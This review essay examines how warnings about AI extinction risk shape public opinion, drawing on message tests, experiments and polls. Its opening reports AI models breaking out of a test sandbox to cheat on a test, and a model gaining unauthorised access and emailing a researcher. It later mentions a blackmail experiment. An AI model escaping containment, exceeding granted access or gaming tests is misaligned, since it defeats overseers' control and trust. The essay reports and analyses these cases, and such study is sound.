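Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences. Many people called it a warning shot, while others put more of the blame on OpenAI's precautions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, told IT Brew that the company had been "maybe a little sloppy" (*OpenAI’s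 cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*).

The incident is good evidence for part of the case that AI could cause extinction. Capable models pursued a goal in a way their developers hadn't intended, and got past the barriers meant to contain them. It doesn't show that a model would seek power for its own purposes, or that one could kill everybody. The story is still relevant even though OpenAI was sloppy, because the usual argument for regulation is that companies will sometimes be careless.

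Listeners who are told only that an AI "escaped" by a script have to guess its motive, and many will imagine a machine that wants its freedom. Saying that the models were cheating on a test is more accurate and makes the story only slightly less striking.

Advocates also have other examples. Booth reports that OpenAI had shut down another internal system after it got out of its test environment, and that Anthropic learned that one of its models had gained unauthorised access when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park.

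### Is it the theme or the real example?

Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction is a weak theme, while Engagious found that people take it seriously once they hear about a real incident. Both can be right, because Engagious never tested extinction alone. Its script opened with harms to jobs and children, the kinds that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. But that opening wasn't enough, since the first-round script also had it and conservatives remained unconvinced about catastrophe.

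The American message test also ran at a time, October 2025, when campaigners could point to real cases of harm to children. Participants in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues ran repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. The break-in at Hugging Face happened nine months later. Extinction was therefore tested against themes with well-known victims, and its low score could reflect either the subject or the lack of an example.

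Some survey answers suggest that the problem is the lack of an example. Stone asked people how worried they were about various outcomes and how likely they thought them. AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control over nuclear weapons frightened people but seemed relatively unlikely to them. The loss of low-paid jobs seemed both worrying and likely. If people are already very afraid, a more frightening message may add little, while evidence that the danger is real could add more.

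Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, asked American voters to assume that various AI harms had happened and say whether the AI companies should be liable. About 70% said yes for a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% for an AI that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, but only 43% for bad help with studying. When they didn't have to decide whether a rogue AI was plausible, voters treated it about as seriously as a teenager's suicide. However, they weren't choosing between these cases, as they would in MaxDiff, and a power cut is far less serious than extinction.

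A vivid story isn't enough by itself, as the therapist message showed. A personal story may also distract people from the policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested AI-written stories that made the distant effects of policies feel personal. In an experiment on science funding, 13% of the comments about the tool's failings described dwelling on a personal predicament instead of the policy. Someone who hears about Hugging Face might likewise conclude that OpenAI needs better computer security, without thinking about superintelligence.

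To separate the effect of the theme from the effect of the example, a study would need to test a jobs message and an extinction message, each with and without a real case. Suppose that, without a case, the jobs message scores 60 out of 100 and the extinction message scores 30. If adding real cases raises jobs to 65 and extinction to 55, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10, so most of extinction's disadvantage came from the missing example. If adding cases raises both scores by 5 points, the gap stays at 30 and the theme caused it. Nobody appears to have run this test since the break-in.

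### The science-fiction problem

Killer-robot films may have made AI takeover seem like fiction. An advocate can either avoid anything that sounds like a film or admit the resemblance and explain why the danger is real anyway. Engagious admitted the resemblance in its second script, which mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the admission gave them a familiar reference point.

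The admission appeared only in the round with the Hugging Face story, so it may have helped only because the script immediately followed it with a real event. The programmer Simon Willison did the same in his headline *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). The comparison was meant to convey how strange the news was, and nobody could dismiss the event as fiction. Without a real case, a speaker who says "I know this sounds like science fiction" may just remind listeners why they doubted the warning.

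The choice of film also matters. *Terminator* suggests armed robots that hate people, which has little to do with models stealing answers to a test. The computer in *2001*, which turns on its crew while trying to complete its mission, is much closer to what researchers mean by misalignment. Participants brought up both films, so a campaigner who invites the comparison can't be sure which one people will think of.

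### Changing the tone but not the claim

None of these tests isolates the effect of provocation by changing a message's tone but not its claim. Trippenbach and colleagues varied their tactics within each theme, but a story about a therapist and a statement of risk differ in both claim and tone.

The anonymous quotations that Toscano and Stone showed to voters have the same problem. A mild statement by Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment got 60% agreement, while an angry one by Senator Josh Hawley, describing AI as working against ordinary people, got 44%. Voters may have preferred the Pope's tone or found less in his statement to disagree with. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer to testing style alone by varying whether a text describes AI in human terms, but human-like wording differs from a joke or a shocking title.

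Alarm about jobs can help win political support. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and finds that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. One script warned that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, without saying who had made the projection, and accused opponents of serving the machines: "They work for the bots. We work for you." It also promised guaranteed work, health care and housing, and these promises may have raised support more than the alarm did. The experiments measured support for a party, which can rise even if viewers don't believe the 75% figure.

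## Randomised experiments with alarming articles

The message tests compared warnings with other warnings, so they couldn't show whether reading about extinction leaves people more worried than reading nothing. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have run the largest experiments with a control group, to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does.

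### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items, all in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

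Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened.

The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point and nobody else changing. On a ten-point version of the question, also in June, the rise was 0.31 points, but this is weaker evidence because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four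 would have looked significant by chance.

The same headlines changed ratings of present harms as follows, compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant after the correction. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly misses significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more people. The June result has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a real fall of up to about 0.2 on a ten-point scale is still possible, which would be a very mild distraction.

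*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that takes extinction seriously, objected to Hoes using the phrase "sci-fi doom" to announce the result, but accepted the finding, reasoning that any bias she had would have pushed it the other way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, raises a better reservation. It points out that the experiments tested individuals, so warnings about extinction could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from present harms.

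The experiments are also relevant to the dismissal hypothesis, although Hoes and Gilardi weren't testing it. If reading about catastrophe mostly made people dismiss the risk, they should have rated existential risk lower than the control group did, but they rated it higher. The average could have risen even if the headlines lowered some readers' ratings, and these were sober headlines in the style of a respected newspaper. Readers also continued to think present harms were more likely than existential ones.

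All this happened in 2024. By September 2026, extinction had entered the mainstream conversation, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), so fewer readers would now be new to the idea. At Soares's Harvard talk, people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least.

### The Doomsday packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* describes an experiment, run between January and May 2026, that mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The researchers gave 100 Americans seven or eight pages to read. They added what they called the Doomsday packet to check that a single reading session could shift anybody's views at all.

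The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment that Drew Spartz turned into a video. After each article, participants answered three questions about it. The researchers kept the 97 people who got at least seven of the nine questions right. Another 718 people, also assigned at random, passed the same kind of test on neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems.

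Readers of the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society less positively, and they lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. The researchers called the evidence for both changes very strong. They found no clear change in worry about losing control of AI, which is surprising for a packet about catastrophe. However, they compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Because the assignment was random, the 718 readers of neutral articles can serve as a comparison group, and they change the picture. The figures below are in points on scales with five answer options:

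| View | Doomsday: before | Doomsday: after | Change | Change after neutral articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing works | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

In the last row, agreement fell in every group because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading. The earlier questions included whether people may come to rely on AI too much, which is easy to accept, while the later ones included whether humans may become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell much less among people who had read the Doomsday packet, so the packet probably made people more worried about losing control. The difference shrinks to about 0.2 points if we compare Doomsday readers only with people who read about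 language models, perhaps because one of those articles also stressed that nobody fully understands how such models work.

The half-point change is about twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines on a scale of the same length, though the questions differed. The researchers also found evidence against any overall shift in views about AI replacing human workers, which suggests that readers responded to what the packet covered rather than becoming gloomier about everything.

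Describing AI in human terms, by contrast, made little or no difference to readers of the neutral articles. The researchers concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style, but they didn't test jokes or shocking titles.

### Fear and hope

In an earlier experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article she had written about AI risk. All three articles warned that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article dealt only with the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

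The fear article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of the fear article's readers chose 7, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Those readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. If the four groups were equal in size, about 27 people chose 7 after reading the fear article, compared with about 6 in the control group.

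Fear didn't win on every outcome:

- All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be chance.
- The fear article did most for a six-month pause in AI development. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to.
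- The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks or to start a conversation about them.

Roniger thinks the hope article did well at winning support for regulation because its readers were more likely to believe regulation would work. This makes sense, since frightened readers have little reason to back regulation if they doubt it would help. Supporting a pause takes less faith in regulators and follows more directly from alarm. An advocate's choice between fear and hope should therefore depend on which policy the campaign supports.

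Readers also found the fear article less credible than the others, and those who doubted an article tended to rate the risk lower. In Roniger's analysis, the fear article raised readers' estimate of the risk by frightening them and lowered it by being less believable, but the first effect was larger. This is the clearest case so far of a message losing credibility while making people take the issue more seriously.

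The explanation is less certain than the main result because, as with amusement in the cartoon experiment, Roniger couldn't assign feelings or belief at random. The articles also differed in more than tone, since only some described solutions. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had little time for the analysis.

### Single victims and menacing pictures

People are more easily frightened by something they can picture. In a 2023 experiment on vivid stories, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to keep their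 length and tone similar.

Concern rose after every story, and significantly more after the versions with a single victim. Readers found those versions more vivid, and the researchers attributed the extra concern to this, based on their analysis. Everyone read about an AI risk, so there was no control group, and some of the rise could come from answering the same question twice. This matters less when comparing the versions, because answering twice affects both equally.

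The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, was the only invented one; the others came from news reports. So a warning may not need a real incident like the break-in at Hugging Face to move people, provided they can imagine the harm happening to someone. Extinction is harder to convey this way. Even if a story follows one person, readers have to believe that the catastrophe could happen to everybody, which they didn't have to believe for the nerve agent story.

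*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment within a nationally representative survey that varied both the text and the image people saw. Text that presented AI as social progress produced more support for the technology than text that presented it as Pandora's box. The images made no difference, whether they showed virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. People who make Terminator memes may therefore be relying on the less persuasive part of the message, although a meme's picture usually also carries the joke, unlike the pictures in this experiment.

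### Tests without an untreated group

Some of the most encouraging results come from the weakest study designs. Alexia Georgiadis tested news articles and videos about extinction for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such dangers. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

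Georgiadis also asked people to rank events that could cause human extinction. She counted them as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or named it for the first time. On average 40% did, ranging from 26% to 64% across surveys. Anyone who ranked AI lower afterwards counted as unaffected, so this measure can't show a backlash, however large. The average estimate can, because it drops when people lower their estimates. It rose by 6.8 points, but without a control group we don't know how much of that rise came from the articles and videos.

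In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. In the largest round, 65% gave the same answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. With so many people moving in each direction, chance could nearly account for the difference.

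One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument itself was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked ninth for raising estimates of the risk but third for seeming compelling. The exact rankings mean little because there were only about 45 people per argument. Still, the placebo's high rating suggests that researchers should be wary of tests that measure only how compelling people find a message.

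The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more, in both directions, than people who typed a number, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. People who chose from a list of ranges gave much lower estimates from the start. An advocate can therefore make a change in opinion look larger through the design of the survey.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although advocates often use it in public. One reader of the survey suggested that many participants learned from it that experts were less worried than they were. The argument mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Quoting the 5% figure may therefore reassure people whose own estimate was higher, though it may alarm someone who had assumed the risk was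 zero.

### When readers also see the other side

In the AI Impacts rounds that showed counterarguments below each argument, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If people had been equally likely to move up or down, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 80 surveys. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

The share of people who became more worried was similar with counterarguments (18%) and without them (20%), but the share who became less worried was much larger with them (53% compared with 15%). The counterarguments seem to have reduced worry among people whose views would otherwise not have changed. This compares different rounds, not randomly assigned groups, and the figures with counterarguments come from only 40 people, so the true gap could be much smaller.

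Even so, the result matters because most of the experiments described here showed people a warning without a reply. The main exception is Soares's talk at Harvard, where the audience heard counterarguments and still became more worried on average. But Soares was there to answer them. On social media, the reply is often the next thing people see, and the original speaker rarely gets to respond.

A rough calculation suggests that the gain from an argument would disappear if one reader in eight also saw counterarguments. In the largest round, 5 more people in every 100 went up than down after reading an argument without any counterargument. Among people who saw counterarguments as well, 35 more in every 100 went down than up. The calculation assumes that all the moves are about the same size.

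None of these experiments included mocking replies, though many replies to a meme contain no argument. Mockery might change fewer minds than a good counterargument, because it gives people no reason to think a warning is false, or it might change more, because onlookers may fear looking foolish if they take the warning seriously.

### From a survey to a feed

The experiment also measured only how the Doomsday packet affects people who read it carefully. They received $16.50, had to pass a test on each article, and took 38 minutes on average to finish the study. A campaign reaches few people like that, and someone scrolling through TikTok can leave within a second.

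Suppose 1,000 people see a link to an alarming article in their feeds, and 50 read it and become half a point more worried, as in the Doomsday experiment. Averaged over all 1,000, the increase is only 0.025 points. It could be smaller still, because the people who stop to read may already be worried. Neither the survey nor the clickbait experiment in which everyone opened the story measured the effect on people like the other 950, who see only the link.

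Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, used a format somewhat closer to a real social media feed. They showed 102 students in China invented posts for Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Every post criticised AI, but some were much more emotional than others, and the supposed posters ranged from recognised experts to popular accounts with no expertise. The more emotional posts made students more anxious about AI, regardless of the supposed poster's expertise.

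They also made AI seem more useful and easier to use, as did posts from experts. Liu and colleagues had expected criticism from experts to have this effect. One possible reason is that a vehement warning from someone who knows the technology also makes it seem powerful. If the same is true of warnings about extinction, a frightening post could leave people more worried about AI and keener to try it. The sample was small, there were no neutral posts for comparison, and the students couldn't scroll past a post because they had to answer questions after each screenshot.

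A more realistic experiment would give people an imitation feed and let them scroll as they liked. Each feed would randomly include an extinction meme, a sober post making the same claim, or neither, and the replies would be friendly, mocking or absent. Afterwards, the researchers would question everyone, including those who never stopped at the post.

### How long the effects last

Participants in all these experiments gave their final answers in the same session in which they saw the material. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied to Georgiadis's articles and videos, the rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4, but nobody has checked. Roniger asked people whether they would look for more information in the next six months, but didn't follow up to see whether they did.

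A short-lived effect could be enough to get someone to sign a petition in front of them. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, though their article concentrates on ratings of risk. A law might take years to pass, so the effect of a warning has to last or people have to hear the warning repeatedly. Repetition could strengthen the effect or make people tired of the warning.

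### Trust in the person giving the warning

In these experiments, researchers often measured how serious people thought the issue was, but rarely measured source credibility. Roniger came closest, but she asked how credible the article was, not how honest or expert its writer seemed. Georgiadis found that people generally trust mainstream media more than YouTube channels, but this doesn't show whether a warning changed that trust. Grace and Young asked how compelling the arguments were. Liu and colleagues chose posters who differed in credibility to study its effects, but never measured whether emotional posts damaged it. They cite earlier work suggesting that emotional language can make scientists seem less trustworthy, which fits the lower credibility of Roniger's fear article.

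Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiment nor the Doomsday packet's questions measured the credibility of whoever gave the warning. Some experiments on alarming articles do report results for "trust" and "credibility", but these refer to the technology. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 Germans read an article that stressed either the risks or the promise of a medical chatbot, and those who read the promising version trusted AI more. This is different from trust in a campaigner, who might even count lower trust in AI as a success.

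The gap is especially a problem for judging provocative messaging because so many of the warnings relied on the authority of respected sources. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines imitated The New York Times, and the Doomsday packet quoted the newspaper itself, a famous scientist and a leading AI company. Readers had good reason to take such sources seriously before reading the warnings. To find out whether readers would take a meme account as seriously, researchers would have to attribute the same text to different sources and ask how honest and knowledgeable each source seemed.

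## What opinion polls show

Participants in those experiments answered questions minutes after reading a single text. People who answer national polls have had years of films, news reports, jokes and arguments about AI, so the polls measure the combined result. Over about a month in September and October 2026, several pollsters asked American adults about extinction and got very different figures.

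Polls differ on how many people worry that AI could wipe out humanity. The highest share was in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll by Public First, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The lowest share was in an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, where 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

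Other pollsters asked about the pace of development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes one by AP-NORC, a research centre that The Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC. The main results were:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
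|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity"? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults, online | Would it be good or bad to slow down AI development? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
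| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, half of them for some questions | How great is the risk of "human extinction due to the growth of AI"? | High 33% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) likewise found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

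### How one public can produce both 33% and 73%

Much of the difference comes from which answers the pollsters added together. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned, while ABC's 33% counts only people who chose "high risk". The figures are much closer if we count only the stronger answers in each poll: 38% were very concerned (Quinnipiac), 37% thought destruction almost certain or a significant risk (Politico), and 33% saw a high risk of extinction (ABC). A headline about the Politico poll alone could accurately report 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers it included.

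People can also be very concerned about something they think is unlikely. A passenger told that a plane has a 2% chance of crashing will be very concerned but still expect to land. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" set an even lower bar, because a danger can threaten humanity without being likely to destroy it.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 35 put the chance that AI will cause extinction at 10% or more, 35 put it between 1% and 10%, and 30 put it below 1%. If people worry about a chance of 1% or more but call it high only at 10% or more, 70% will say they are worried and 35% will say the risk is high, even if they all answer honestly and nobody changes their mind.

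Extinction came last among the dangers listed in the ABC poll. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). People rating a list like this may save "high risk" for the dangers that seem most likely, and rate extinction lower than they would if it were the only question.

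These figures also don't measure how many people fear a misaligned AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73% could have been thinking of terrorists or governments.

### Pausing, slowing down and stopping

Wording matters at least as much when pollsters ask what should be done. In April 2023, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about pausing some kinds of AI development, which 69% supported and 13% opposed. In the Politico poll three years later, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% to continue.

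Support for a pause was 21 points lower in the Politico poll than in the 2023 poll, but the two results don't form a trend because the questions differed. The 2023 question described a warning from industry leaders and gave no argument against a pause. The Politico poll offered a reason for each choice, either that AI is already "good enough" or that more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The proposed pauses also differed, since the one in the 2023 question would have ended after six months.

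Slowing AI development is more popular than stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Campaigners for a halt can count on only the 30%, not the combined 77%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, slowing down had more than four times as many supporters as opponents, but about a third of people were unsure or gave no answer, and either side may still be able to win them over.

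### Which trends are real

Pollsters can show a trend only by asking the same question in the same way more than once. PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative opinion column, called the Politico result a "sea change in less than a year", but the earlier poll it used for comparison was about whether people favoured data centres.

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears produced a similar false jump. In April 2026, 51.9% of its 1,221 participants were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, the third most common fear, and 49.7% feared its effect on the economy, the seventh most common. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, said that AI had entered the top ten for the first time, but also that this was the first year the survey included specific questions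 about AI.

Pollsters have asked two questions more than once. The first is how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports how 1,110 adults answered a question with the same wording in late 2024. The second question, which Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021, is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited.

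| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | | 37% |
| December 2022 | | 38% |
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| July–August 2023 | | 52% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| August 2024 | | 51% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| June 2025 | | 50% |
| June 2026 | | 52% |

Concern about extinction fell by 10 points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while general unease about AI hardly changed after the summer of 2023. AI memes already existed, but the fall came before the creator bootcamps, the Replacement.AI billboards and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so it is hard to attribute to them. It followed the soberly worded open letters of 2023, whose effect may have worn off as news coverage turned to other subjects.

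Concern has since risen again, at least on the political left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about three in ten Americans and nobody else changed their mind, the 19-point rise would add about 6 points to the national figure.

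General attitudes moved much less. Pew's measure of unease was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, though the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs had grown from 64% to 71% in two years. Pew conducted that survey just before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, but Quinnipiac also found little change afterward. In late September, 53% of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the margin of error.

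The share of people who think AI is moving too fast seems equally stable, but the pollsters offered different answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in October. However, 16% of Pew's participants chose "not sure", while almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was undecided. If Pew's undecided participants had split like the rest, its figure would have been about 75%, and the share would seem to have fallen since February.

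### The party split

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. Every 2026 poll below shows more concern on the left, but the size of the gap varies. The table adds three other YouGov surveys: one from early 2026 about technology in general, one about the speed of AI (YouGov, 2026), and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted with The Economist.

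| Poll in 2026 | View | On the left | On the right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early in the year | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% of Democrats | 66% of Republicans | 5 |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
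| YouGov, September | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% of Democrats | About 50% of Republicans | About 25 |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 40% of Democrats | 24% of Republicans | 16 |

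The partisan gap in concern about the speed of AI grew from 5 points in June to about 25 in October, nearly all because Republicans' answers changed. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so some of the change may not be real. If it is, Republicans became less concerned during the months when OpenAI's models broke into another company and several industry leaders called for a slowdown.

An obvious explanation is that people took cues from their party. In mid-September President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", which PJ Media praised as leadership, while Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence. Public First conducted the Politico poll around the time of Trump's remark, and most later polls found larger gaps, but the questions differed too much to tell how much the remark contributed.

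The partisan split is only partial. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) broke down the Politico results and found that 17% of both Trump voters and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The main difference was in the next category, where 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk. Republicans also disagree among themselves. The ABC poll found that 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. It also found that 54% of all Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

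The conservative figure in YouGov's series could also be flat because large changes cancelled out. Of 100 conservatives, 45 might have been worried in 2023. If the break-in then alarmed 12 of the others, while 13 of the 45 decided that the whole subject was left-wing hysteria, 44 would be worried in 2026. Conservatives would then have polarised among themselves as well as from liberals. Or hardly anyone on the right may have changed their mind. Pollsters would have to question the same people repeatedly to find out which happened.

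Concern among conservatives hasn't fallen since 2023, which suggests that provocative messages haven't led them to dismiss the danger. But concern could also have stayed flat because the messages lowered it while events raised it. Even a clear fall could have come from Trump's remark or from seeing Sanders lead the opposition, rather than from memes.

### Russia and other countries

The campaigns described here were mostly in English and aimed mainly at Americans and Britons, so opinion elsewhere offers a rough comparison. In November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 Russians whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, 59% said justified, 31% said exaggerated and 10% couldn't say.

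This question comes closer to testing the dismissal hypothesis than any question in the American polls, because it offers dismissal as an answer. Most Russians didn't choose that answer, and few of them are likely to have seen the campaigns' billboards in San Francisco or TikToks from Berkeley. Many people evidently take loss of control seriously without having seen those campaigns. But Russians watch the same films as Americans and have their own jokes and lurid headlines about AI, so the poll doesn't show what people would think without provocative messages.

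Age differences in concern about AI also don't establish that social media is the cause. The Los Angeles Times reported that Americans under 30 are more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60. This may be because young Americans watch more videos about AI or because they are looking for their first jobs. In Russia the pattern is reversed, with 49% of people aged 18 to 29 saying fears of losing control were justified, compared with 68% of people over 60.

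Fewer people appear worried about AI when polls ask them to compare dangers. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. A person who sees AI as a real threat could still leave it out if three other dangers seemed more likely.

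### Credit and blame for the messaging

Concern about extinction from AI rose steeply among liberals and held steady among conservatives in the years when bootcamps, parody billboards, "murder" titles and a blunt bestseller appeared. This is evidence against a general collapse in the subject's credibility, which should have left fewer people worried. Provocative messaging may still have done some damage, since concern could have risen more without it.

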